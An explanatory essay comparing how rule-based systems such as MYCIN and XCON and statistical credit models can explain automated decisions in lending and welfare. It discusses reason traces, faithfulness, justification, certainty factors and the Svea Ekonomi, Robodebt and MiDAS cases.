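# Explaining automated decisions in regulated business: statistical models compared with rule-based inference

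## What counts as explaining an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person or a transaction with little or no human involvement. Banks use such software to grant or refuse loans, insurers use it to price policies and settle claims, and both use it to flag payments that look like fraud or money laundering. Regulation often requires these businesses to give reasons for a particular outcome, and how well they can do so depends heavily on the software. Some systems apply rules that people wrote, while others compute a score using numbers fitted to past cases, and people cannot read those numbers as reasons.

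"Explain" has no settled meaning here, even in official usage. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on how regulators should treat AI models, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so. They note that NIST, the US standards institute, reverses the two terms. US regulators take explainability to mean how a system turns inputs into outputs, while the OECD takes it to mean that the people affected can understand how the outcome came about. A firm could easily satisfy one of these definitions and miss another.

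### Rules and scores

A hypothetical loan applicant has a monthly income of 4,000, monthly debt payments of 1,800, an 18-month credit history and one missed payment in the past year.

A rule-based system would hold those four items as facts. It also has a set of if-then rules and an engine, a program that finds the rules whose conditions the facts meet, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. A lender might write one rule that counts debt payments above 40 per cent of income as a heavy debt burden, and another that refuses anyone with a heavy burden and a missed payment in the past year. The applicant's payments are 45 per cent of income, so the engine concludes that the debt burden is heavy. It then applies the second rule, and the lender turns the applicant down. This is rule-based inference, and it goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s.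 In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) recall that MYCIN, an early medical program, could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis, but that such systems proved brittle and hard to scale once the data became messy.

A statistical model starts from past cases instead. The lender collects the records of earlier borrowers, notes who repaid, and has a computer adjust the numbers in a formula or program until its output fits those outcomes as well as possible. For a new applicant the model then gives a score, often an estimated probability. A score is not yet a decision, because somebody has to choose a cut-off. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the whole arrangement as

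$$\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = 1 \text{ if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $\tilde{x}$ stands for the facts the lender has on file, $\hat{p}$ for the model's estimate of the probability of repayment, $\tau$ for the cut-off, and 1 for approval. If the model puts the applicant at 0.88 and the lender lends only above 0.90, the answer is no. Lower the cut-off to 0.85 and the same person with the same score gets the loan. The cut-off fixes how many good borrowers the lender will turn away in order to avoid bad ones. Data can inform that choice but cannot make it, and Freiesleben and colleagues call it an ethical decision.

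Four types of statistical model are common in this field. Logistic regression multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fitted weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Lenders often turn the weights into points to make a scorecard.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Once some values are known, such as whether a borrower has missed a payment, a program can calculate the probabilities of the unknown ones, such as whether the borrower will default.

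A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions and assigns each applicant a number based on the answers. In one common type, the computer builds the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

A neural network passes the facts through layers of simple units, each combining the outputs of the layer before. Deep learning uses many layers. To train the network, developers run past cases through it and change its numbers to reduce the error. The image-recognition network that made deep learning famous in 2012 had 60 million such numbers, according to *Explaining AI systems* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), an article on the French data protection authority's website.

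The distinction between rules and statistics is less sharp than this suggests. Berkouk and colleagues describe a toy program with a single rule, which classifies an animal as a giraffe rather than a cat if its neck takes up more than 30 per cent of its body. A person chose to look at necks, but the 30 per cent threshold came from counting labelled photographs. Lending rules can also combine human judgement with statistics. The 40 per cent limit above might come from a credit committee's judgement or from a spreadsheet of past defaults, and the engine's list of applied rules would look identical either way.

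### Four things people mean by an explanation

Anyone who asks the lender to explain the refusal, including the applicant, may want the trace, meaning the steps that produced the output. A rule-based system can keep a reason trace, which records in order the facts and rules that produced the conclusion. The steps of a statistical model can also be inspected, including every multiplication in a neural network. But Berkouk and colleagues observe that the sequence of multiplications has no direct relation to anything the network's developers had in mind, so it makes no sense to a reader. Rules don't guarantee a usable trace in practice either. The same article cites a 2023 report on public administrations that calculate allowances with plain rules and still cannot explain the results, because the code is decades old and each change in the law added another layer.

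An account is faithful if it matches those steps. Faithfulness becomes a pressing concern when the lender offers something other than the trace itself, such as a summary or an after-the-fact explanation, which a separate method computes for a model nobody can follow. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an account is to people. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model. They argue that asking readers whether an explanation seems faithful doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also want models described as interpretable by design to face the same checks as other models, and they treat faithfulness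 as a matter of degree.

According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. The paper is about language models, but the principle applies more widely. Say the lender tells the applicant that the missed payment decided the matter. Anyone who believes this will predict approval for the same applicant without the missed payment. The lender can run that case through the model, and if the result is still a refusal, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. The observer has to predict the model's output, including its mistakes, rather than whether the borrower would repay. This distinction matters because Jacovi and Goldberg show that an explanation can help people do a task better without reflecting the model at all, merely by looking more sensible when the model happens to be right.

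Justification concerns why the steps are right. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on research in the social sciences, treats it as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. The applicant was refused partly because of a 40 per cent limit, and whether that limit is sensible or lawful is a question of justification. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, thinks justification is what consumers most need and least often get. Górski says they receive either too little (a remark that an AI system was involved) or too much (formulas and weights with no link to their own situation), and would therefore read the European right to an explanation as covering legal justification as well.

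There is some disagreement about what a justification should cover. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, apply the word to the model as a whole, asking whether the firm is entitled to use the model on all applicants. Part of the answer is the model's record of correct predictions, which testers can establish without being able to read the model. This seems right but incomplete, because a lender whose model predicts well on average may still have no acceptable reason to offer for a particular refusal.

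The timing of a reason also matters. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, draws on the law on public bodies, where US courts distrust reasons that an agency supplies only after its decision. Banks are mostly not public bodies, but they face the same problem, because a good reason thought of later may justify a refusal without accurately describing why it was made.

Finally, the applicant may want information that helps them dispute the decision or succeed in a later application. Huang and Grote call the first contestability and the second recourse. Recourse takes the decision as correct. Under the two rules above, the applicant could cut monthly debt payments from 1,800 to 1,600, which is exactly 40 per cent of income, and apply again. Contesting starts from the suspicion that the lender got it wrong, perhaps because another bank reported a missed payment that never happened. Huang and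 Grote ask only that the information show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, not that it prove the error.

One explanation will rarely serve both recourse and challenge. The standard proposal in machine-learning research is the counterfactual explanation, which tells people what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. For recourse, the change must be one the person can make. For a challenge, as Huang and Grote point out, the most revealing changes are often to attributes like race, gender or age, which people cannot readily alter and which the lender may have had no legitimate reason to use. Freiesleben and colleagues look for other grounds for a challenge in incorrect data on file, omitted evidence that would have reversed the decision, and other models that fit the past cases equally well but produce the opposite decision.

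### Passing one test and failing another

In July 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a Finnish man in his thirties, from a thinly populated rural area, credit to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that when he asked for reasons, the company first told him it didn't have to give any, and then referred to a score from an outside service. He had no payment defaults on file, and nobody had looked at his income. The score was based on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. The service awarded points according to how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

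Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman needed more than a year to investigate, but the resulting trace was about as clear as a trace can be, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it misdescribed the scoring. The system failed on justification. The company cited economic reasons, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Finland's equality tribunal found multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice in March 2018 and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. The country's data protection authority later addressed the missing explanation too, ordering the company to tell a complainant what logic its automated decisions followed, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

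The theories above do not cover the man's two complaints equally well. His complaint that nobody had checked his income concerns the kind of neglected evidence Freiesleben and colleagues have in mind. Their theory does not cover his objection to points for gender and language, because they deliberately take the lender's own principles as given and ask only whether the lender applied them to correct beliefs. Huang and Grote's version does cover that objection.

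A clear trace can even make people less likely to challenge a decision. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which 8,860 adults judged five invented credit decisions, three of them wrong. Some people saw only the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants. Others saw which items it had used and how much each counted, and one group also saw the exact decision rule. In one case the algorithm had rejected somebody with an annual income of 180,000 purely because of debt collection accounts. Of the people who saw only the data, 77 per cent challenged that decision. The share was 18 percentage points lower among those who also had the rule and the other details.

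Adding the rule to an otherwise identical explanation reduced the detection of wrong decisions by 2 to 12 points, depending on the error. Yet people who saw the rule felt more confident that they could challenge a decision than people who saw only the data. Belton and colleagues suspect that readers check whether the algorithm followed its rule and forget to ask whether the rule is a good one, though the experiment did not test that directly. The researchers used their own predictions of who would miss a payment to define which decisions were wrong, and someone who has just lost a loan may read more carefully than a paid volunteer. Still, this large randomised experiment counts against the assumption that more detail about the workings always helps the customer.

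### Who is asking

Someone affected by an automated decision most needs grounds to challenge it. They need an explanation of their own case that identifies a fact they can dispute or a step they can take, and have little use for a description of the whole model. They also cannot easily check whether the explanation is faithful, as when a loan applicant has only the lender's account. Huang and Grote note that a firm may prefer not to reveal its own errors, and that when many counterfactual explanations are true, it can choose the ones that suit it.

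Internal reviewers, staff who test models and are independent of the people who built them, check whether explanations are faithful. They use explanations to look for faults across the whole range of applicants, including groups the model treats oddly. A persuasive but inaccurate explanation is worse for them than none, because it leads them to look in the wrong place.

An auditor or supervisor usually comes from outside the firm, after the decision, and starts with the records the firm kept. They first check the trace, meaning whether anyone can reconstruct the refusal from the file. A supervisor will then want the justification, in Huang and Grote's broad sense of whether the firm should be using this model at all. According to guidance from the international association of insurance supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information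 than customers do. But even a complete file can be false. Brandes built automatic checks for decision records and tried them on synthetic examples, and a false record could pass every check. To find out whether a record is true, the auditor needs evidence from outside it, such as a fresh run of the same model on the same inputs.

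## How does a rule-based system record its reasons, and what does the record leave out?

Nobody can rerun a decision without a record of what went into it, and rule-based systems are the easiest place to see what such a record contains. Take the same applicant as before, and give the lender a slightly different policy. The 40 per cent limit on debt payments stays, and the overcommitment rule classes anyone above it as overcommitted. A new short-history rule declines anyone who is overcommitted and has less than 24 months of credit history. The reason trace would look like this:

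1. Facts on file: monthly income 4,000; monthly debt payments 1,800; credit history 18 months.
2. Overcommitment rule: 1,800 / 4,000 = 45 per cent, which is more than 40. The applicant is overcommitted.
3. Short-history rule: the applicant is overcommitted, and 18 is less than 24. Decline.

Anyone with a calculator can check this and see what would have changed the result. Payments of 1,600 or less, an income of 4,500 or more, or another six months of credit history would each have been enough. The missed payment on the applicant's file makes no difference, because neither rule uses it.

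That reading is safe only if these two rules are the lender's whole policy. The lender might also decline anyone who has both a short history and a missed payment in the past year. If the engine stops at the first refusal, the trace would look the same, but an applicant with both who cuts payments to 1,600 and reapplies next week would be refused again. The trace contains only the rules that produced the decision, so the lender also needs the other rules to work out what would have reversed it. The lender should run the changed application through every rule before telling anyone that 1,600 is low enough.

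### Chaining, and the questions WHY and HOW

The engine above used forward chaining, which starts from the facts and applies rules until it reaches a decision. Backward chaining starts from the question, here whether to decline. The engine looks for a rule that ends in "decline" and finds the short-history rule, which depends on whether the applicant is overcommitted. Determining that becomes the new goal and leads to the overcommitment rule, which requires the payments and the income, so the engine asks for them. It asks about credit history only after that. If the payments had been 1,500, it would have dropped the short-history rule without asking about credit history.

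Given the same facts and no conflicting rules, forward and backward chaining reach the same answer. The advantage of backward chaining is that every question has a purpose, which the engine can record.

MYCIN, the medical program, worked backwards in this way to identify infections and recommend antibiotics. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how doctors could interrupt it. In one session, the user typed WHY in response to a question about whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. MYCIN printed its current goal, to find the category of the organism, and the rule it was trying to apply. It separated the three conditions it had already established from the one still open. When the user typed WHY again, MYCIN showed the rule one level up, which would use the category to identify the organism.

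The HOW command traced the reasoning in the other direction. When the user asked how MYCIN had established one of the conditions, the system identified the rule it had used and the weight it had attached to the conclusion. For another condition, it printed that the user had supplied the fact, along with the number of the question the user had answered.

MYCIN could answer questions about its reasoning because it kept what Scott and colleagues call a history tree. Each branching point was a goal, with a note of whether the program had asked the user or tried rules. The tree also recorded which condition had failed for every rule that failed, so people could ask why something did not happen. For example, a refused borrower might want to know why the lender ignored a parent's offer to guarantee the loan. A history tree could show that the engine tried the guarantor rule and dropped it because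 the file contained no signed guarantee, so the borrower would know which document to send.

MYCIN produced the English wording of its explanations from the rules themselves. The rules were built from about 60 standard components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule it had used. An explanation produced this way can hardly misdescribe the steps. Swartout (1983) points out in *XPLAIN* that prewritten messages are riskier because a programmer can change the code and forget to update the message.

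Many businesses now keep their rules in decision tables, in which each row is a rule. The lender's policy might look like this:

| Debt payments as a share of income | Credit history | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | Under 24 months | Decline |
| Over 40% | 24 months or more | Send to a credit officer |
| 40% or less | Any | Continue to the next check |

Gaps and overlaps are easy to find in a table this size. Every applicant falls into exactly one row, so the trace need only contain the applicant's facts, the row number and the table version. Where rows overlap, the author has to choose which one applies, for instance the first matching row. This choice is known as the hit policy in Decision Model and Notation, a common standard for such tables. Under a first-row policy, reordering the rows can change decisions even if no row is edited.

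### Repeating the decision a year later

To reproduce the refusal after a year, the lender would need to have kept:

- the facts exactly as the engine received them, including any blanks, with their source and date
- the version of every rule, threshold and definition then in force
- the order in which the engine applied the rules, and its method of choosing when several applied at once
- the version of the engine itself.

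Suppose the lender later raises its limit from 40 to 45 per cent. The applicant's payments are exactly 45 per cent of income, which is no longer over the limit, so a rerun under the new rules would not produce a refusal. An auditor who sees only the current rules might conclude that the original decision was a mistake.

The order in which the engine applies rules is easier to overlook. A bank might have a loyalty rule that sends overcommitted applicants to a credit officer if they have been customers for five years. An overcommitted applicant who had saved with the bank for five years but borrowed for only 18 months would meet the conditions of both the loyalty rule and the short-history rule. Whichever rule the engine applied first would close the case.

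The choice of rule can depend on the order in which the computer loaded the data, which nobody thought of as policy. *Conflict Resolution*, a page of teaching notes from the University of Texas at Austin, explains that OPS5, a rule language used for early commercial systems, favoured rules that used the data most recently added to its memory. Under that method, our saver is refused if the computer loaded the credit history last, and referred to a credit officer if it loaded the customer record last. The facts and the rules are the same in both cases, so nobody could reproduce the result with confidence from a file that contained only those.

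### What the authors of the rules knew

A complete trace still won't show why the limit is 24 months. William Clancey ran into this problem when he joined the MYCIN project in 1975. One of its rules was that doctors should not prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to young children. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but still didn't understand why the rule was correct.

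The reason for the rule is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, observes that MYCIN didn't contain this reason. The program could give good advice without it, but a doctor treating a dangerously infected child needs it to judge when saving the child's life justifies breaking the rule and risking blackened teeth.

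The lender's credit officers are in a similar position when an applicant has 18 months of credit history in this country but ten years of spotless borrowing in another. If the 24-month rule exists because short files contain too little evidence, the foreign record is a good reason for an exception. If the lender adopted the rule because recent arrivals had defaulted more often, the foreign record may not help, and the lender may have a discrimination problem.

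Clancey noticed the gap while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. MYCIN recorded neither the reasons for individual rules nor the reasons for the order in which it pursued questions. Some of this order was arbitrary, because MYCIN tried competing rules in numerical order, which depended on when somebody had typed them in. Elsewhere the order had a purpose. A rule about alcoholic patients first checked that the patient was over 17, because the people who wrote it assumed that children aren't alcoholics. The system didn't record that assumption, so someone reading the trace would see an age check with no indication of its purpose.

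Even a rule laid out readably could leave out the reasoning behind it. One MYCIN rule was a table of five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid, each with weights for and against several types of meningitis. The expert behind it could sum it up by saying that low values suggest a virus and high ones suggest bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis, but the table contained only the numbers. Clancey thought that a doctor new to MYCIN would find it very hard to change them without first hearing why they were right.

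Asking the people who wrote the rules may not recover the missing reasons. Clancey found that doctors very often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or took so long to give reasons that they were clearly not recalling steps they had consciously taken. Explanations also have no natural stopping point. The tetracycline explanation soon leads into chemistry, and most people are satisfied long before that. How much to include depends on what the reader already knows and wants to do.

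Swartout was working on the same problem at MIT, using the Digitalis Advisor, a program that helped doctors set doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. The program could already translate its steps into English, but these explanations weren't much use. One listed how the program had added a thyroid condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was bookkeeping. A doctor could just about guess that the program would lower the dose, but could not find out why. Swartout compares such a program to a cook who can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

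XPLAIN dealt with this by having a computer write the advice program from the reasons behind it. Developers supplied medical facts and general principles. For example, one fact was that low potassium and high digitalis each make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over setting its rhythm, which can be fatal. One principle was to give less of a drug to a patient who has a condition that adds to its dangers. XPLAIN combined the principle with each matching fact to produce a specific instruction, in this case to check potassium and reduce the digitalis dose if potassium is low. It recorded how it produced the instruction, so when a doctor asked why the program needed the potassium level, it could explain the danger to the heart.

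Writing the reasons down also exposed a mistake. The old program treated myxedema, a thyroid disorder, as something that made patients more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema did not fit the general principle, so Swartout checked the medical literature and found that the disorder slows the removal of the drug from the body. The program should have accounted for it in a different calculation. A trace of the old program would have recorded its steps accurately but repeated the medical error every time.

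This is good evidence that recording reasons can improve rules as well as explanations, though it comes from one program in one branch of medicine, and XPLAIN rebuilt major portions of the Digitalis Advisor but not all of it. A lender could write its policy in the same way, starting from a principle such as "do not lend where repayment would leave too little to live on". It would then have to define how much is too little, and for whom. Most lenders would probably settle for a written memo beside each rule, which is cheaper but can fall out of date, as a prewritten message can.

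Swartout also saw a use for old versions of the program. An earlier version of the Digitalis Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage once potassium fell below a threshold, and a later version reduced it on a sliding scale. A doctor returning after a long break might wonder why the cut was now so much smaller. If the system kept both versions and the reason for the change, it could explain the difference. Such a record would also help a borrower whom a lender refused in March and accepted in June, even though the borrower's finances had not changed.

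Ten years later, in the 1993 article, Clancey no longer regarded justifications as objective proof that a rule is correct, because people can construct any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change. They are better seen as design rationales, which record what went wrong when the previous version of the rule was in use. For the lender's 40 per cent limit, "lowered from 45 after a review of defaults among borrowers between 40 and 45" would be a better entry than "heavy debts are risky", because a reviewer can check it.

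Even perfect reasons would leave some questions open, such as what the system's terms mean. In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the Digitalis Advisor and ask any questions that occurred to them. Some were confused by the program's questions. One wanted to know whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but not changing. Loan forms have the same problem. If one applicant counts rent as a monthly debt payment and another doesn't, the engine will correctly apply the overcommitment rule to two different quantities.

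### Six thousand rules

The two-rule lender is small enough for one person to understand completely. The best-documented case of what happens as a rule-based system grows is XCON, which the computer manufacturer DEC used to check customers' orders and work out where each component should go in the cabinets. XCON chained forward from the order to a full specification.

According to *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a DEC employee, XCON had about 750 rules when Carnegie Mellon University delivered it in 1980. It had about 1,000 roughly a year later, when DEC's own staff could take over its maintenance, and 2,500 by the time Polit wrote in the mid-1980s. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules after seven years, with about half of them changing every year, which works out to around 12 every working day.

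Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* credits XCON with 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent and savings of 25 million dollars a year. Soloway and colleagues also call its performance satisfactory, but they complain that it was becoming harder to change.

An engineer could easily read an individual rule. The University of Texas at Austin's *OPS-5 Rules* gives an invented example in XCON's style. The rule applies when the current task is to choose a power supply for a cabinet that needs more than 5 amps and has more than 7 units of space. It installs a particular power supply, subtracts 7 from the space, deletes the current task and creates a new one for the power cord.

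Much of the rule, though, creates and deletes tasks, which controls which rules can apply next and has nothing to do with power supplies. To predict the rule's effect, the engineer has to know which rules create the power-supply task, which respond to the power-cord task, and which others change the amount of space. Among 6,200 rules, there are about 19 million pairs that might interact. The great majority never will, but anyone who edits a rule has to know which pairs do.

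Polit describes DEC's first maintenance group as engineers with little background in AI who needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon. DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that DEC's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so the company divided the rules into modules and let people specialise. DEC also designed a new rule language for XCON's successor.

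Some of this trouble came from the way DEC wrote its rules. Wright and colleagues built a similar system for telephone equipment at AT&T, where some products changed nearly as fast as DEC's. They kept the facts about products apart from the instructions for using them, in a deliberately limited language that let the computer detect many contradictions. They say that product experts could read the result with a little help, though they were describing their own system. The approach makes sense for lenders too. A bank can have a program search for cases where two rules give the same applicant different results, and can run last year's applications through a new version of the rules before using it.

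Lending policy probably changes more slowly than a computer catalogue, so XCON is close to a worst case. But slow changes also accumulate, as they did in the French benefit systems mentioned earlier after decades of amendments to the law.

Words can also change their meaning as the rules multiply. In MYCIN, the term "significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination, because different rule writers found it convenient. Clancey called this concept broadening. The advice remained correct, but the rules became harder to understand. At the lender, the credit card team might mark anyone with a large overdraft as overcommitted. Loan applicants would then receive refusals for being "overcommitted" even when their debt payments were well under 40 per cent of income. Clancey first hoped that a better-organised rule language would prevent this, but by 1993 he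 thought it happened to any set of concepts people keep using.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

Readable rules can also be wrong on a large scale. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, sought to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's regulator of banks and insurers. In essence, the scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits.

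Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and then lost the job would have an annual income of 26,000 dollars, or an average of 1,000 dollars over 26 fortnights. The person had correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the comparison would show 1,000 dollars of undeclared income in each of those 13 fortnights, and a corresponding debt.

This calculation was also rule-based. It used only division and subtraction, with no numbers fitted to past cases, and its trace would have been shorter than the loan applicant's. Like Clancey's tetracycline rule, it depended on something outside the program, but Clancey's rule depended on true facts, while this calculation assumed that people earn the same amount all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report for the official inquiry,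 points out that this is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission before one was set up, estimates the illegitimate debts at 1.73 billion Australian dollars, raised against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost 752 million dollars, often through private debt collectors.

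Readability did help people find the error. Anyone who knew about the averaging could construct a counterexample like the one above without access to the software. By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that many tribunal decisions rejected the use of averaging.

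Yet the government continued to raise debts solely on averaged income until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Albanese's prime ministerial statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's finding that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" but seems more startled by the many other ways in which the scheme failed the public.

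The simple rule therefore stayed in use for three years after it was widely criticised. Understanding the rule was not enough for an individual's defence either. The person also needed evidence of actual earnings in each fortnight, perhaps from five years earlier, and a former casual worker may well have thrown the payslips away. Even a perfectly clear trace could show such a person which number was wrong without providing the evidence to prove it.

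Michigan's unemployment agency had a comparable failure with MiDAS, a system it switched on in October 2013. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' statements and other records, and sometimes spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, or gave answers that matched certain patterns, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud with no human involvement. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, on top of repayment. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings and concluded that about 93 per cent were wrong.

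These fraud findings came from fixed conditions, as far as the litigation over them describes the process. MiDAS as a whole is harder to classify than Robodebt, because the agency also bought fraud-detection software from an analytics company. The error, treating silence as evidence of intent to deceive, is easy to state. But stating it was little help to claimants who never saw the questionnaire because it had gone to an online account they no longer checked. Nobody could have worked out the 93 per cent figure from the rules alone, either. The agency's staff had to reopen the cases and find out what the claimants had done.

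## Why is it harder to give reasons for a probability?

It is much harder to list the reasons for a probability because the effect of each fact depends on the other facts, including some that nobody has looked up yet. Still, a probability seems an obvious improvement on a rule like the one in MiDAS, which treated an unanswered questionnaire as a sign of fraud. Failure to respond might instead raise the probability of fraud from 2 per cent to 5 per cent, and an investigator would then look for other evidence before accusing anyone.

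The classic account of the problem, Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), contrasts uncertain reasoning with logic. Logical rules have two convenient properties, locality and detachment. Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, credits Pearl with separating them and illustrates them with the geometric rule that if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect. Locality means that anyone who knows the lines are parallel can conclude that they do not intersect, whatever else they know. Detachment means that they can draw this conclusion whether they measured the lines or used another rule to work out that they were parallel.

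The lender's overcommitment rule has both properties. Once it classes an applicant as overcommitted, nothing else on the file can change that, and the short-history rule can use the result without rechecking the payments and income. A reason trace can be as short as three lines because each line stays true whatever anyone adds to the file later.

### One missed payment, two possible causes

Suppose a lender wants to know whether a customer is in financial distress. Distress affects 10 per cent of customers and bank errors affect another 10 per cent, and the two are independent, so that having one makes the other neither more nor less likely. A customer misses a payment exactly when at least one of them occurs. Out of 100 customers, there would on average be:

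| | Bank error | No bank error |
|---|---|---|
| In distress | 1 (payment missed) | 9 (payment missed) |
| Not in distress | 9 (payment missed) | 81 (payment made) |

Nineteen customers miss a payment and ten of them are in distress, so

$$P(\text{distress} \mid \text{missed payment}) = \frac{0.1}{0.19} \approx 53\%.$$

Then the bank confirms that it made an error. The customer must now be one of the ten in the first column, and one of those is in distress. The probability falls back to 10 per cent, as it was before the customer missed anything. If the bank had instead ruled out an error, the customer would have to be one of the nine at the top of the second column, and distress would be certain.

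Researchers call it "explaining away" when evidence for one cause of an event makes another cause less likely. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, use an example from Kim and Pearl. Mr Holmes learns that his burglar alarm has gone off, then hears a radio report of an earthquake. An earthquake had triggered the alarm once before, so the report makes a burglary less likely, even though burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated.

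Given a rule such as "if the customer missed a payment, the customer is in distress", the engine would add distress to the facts and have no instruction to remove it when the bank's confirmation arrived. Locality was harmless in the overcommitment rule, but it causes a mistake here.

Detachment also fails. Suppose the lender hears about the bank error first and infers that the payment must have failed. The chance of distress is still 10 per cent, even though the missed payment is now certain and a rule gives a 53 per cent chance of distress after a missed payment. The 53 per cent figure is for a lender who sees a missed payment and knows nothing about its cause.

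A sensible lender would add an exception for confirmed bank errors. That works when there are only a few exceptions and somebody has thought of them. Pearl argues that an uncertain rule summarises exceptions that nobody had the time or knowledge to list, and that the wording of two such rules doesn't show how their unlisted exceptions interact. Heckerman and Horvitz show that a rule base can give the right answers if it has a rule for almost every combination of observations, but the number of rules then grows exponentially. Ten yes-or-no observations already make 1,024 combinations.

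The 53 per cent also depends on information missing from the file. An adequate explanation would have to mention that nobody has asked the bank yet, but a trace that contains only the facts and rules used would omit this.

### Certainty factors

MYCIN's developers wanted rules that could handle doubtful evidence and that doctors could still add one at a time, so in the mid-1970s Shortliffe and Buchanan devised certainty factors. Each rule carries a number between -1 and 1, usually an expert's estimate of how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. A factor of 0.9 therefore does not mean that the conclusion is 90 per cent likely.

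According to Heckerman, many AI researchers at the time doubted that probability was practical. The usual shortcut assumed that exactly one diagnosis was true and that, for any given diagnosis, the pieces of evidence were independent. Doctors knew that these assumptions were often false. Certainty factors seemed to avoid them, and a rule's number stayed the same whatever other rules the system contained.

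When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors $a$ and $b$, the combined factor is $a + b - ab$. For example, a lender might give "missed payment, so distress" a factor of 0.9 and "several loan applications in a month, so distress" a factor of 0.5. Together they give 0.9 + 0.5 - 0.45 = 0.95. The order in which the factors are combined doesn't affect the total, which can never exceed 1. When one rule's conclusion is another rule's condition, the program multiplies the factors.

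Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that this scheme contains probability after all. The link is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Customers in distress always miss the payment in the example above, and 10 per cent of the others do, so the ratio is 10. One conversion that fits the combination formula exactly is

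$$CF = \frac{\lambda - 1}{\lambda} \quad \text{for } \lambda \geq 1,$$

where $\lambda$ is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 becomes 0.9 and a ratio of 2 becomes 0.5. Probability theory says to multiply the ratios of independent pieces of evidence, which gives 20, and 20 converts to 0.95, the same figure as before.

The formula is right only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both among customers in distress and among everyone else. Suppose three credit agencies report the missed payment, each having copied it from the same bank. Three factors of 0.9 combine to 0.999, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and a 99 per cent chance of distress. The right answer is still 53 per cent, because the second and third reports add no information. Heckerman makes the same point with radio, television and newspaper reports of deaths at Chernobyl that all come from one source.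 A MYCIN-style explanation would list the three credit reports as separate reasons. It would accurately describe what the program did but make the evidence look much stronger than it was.

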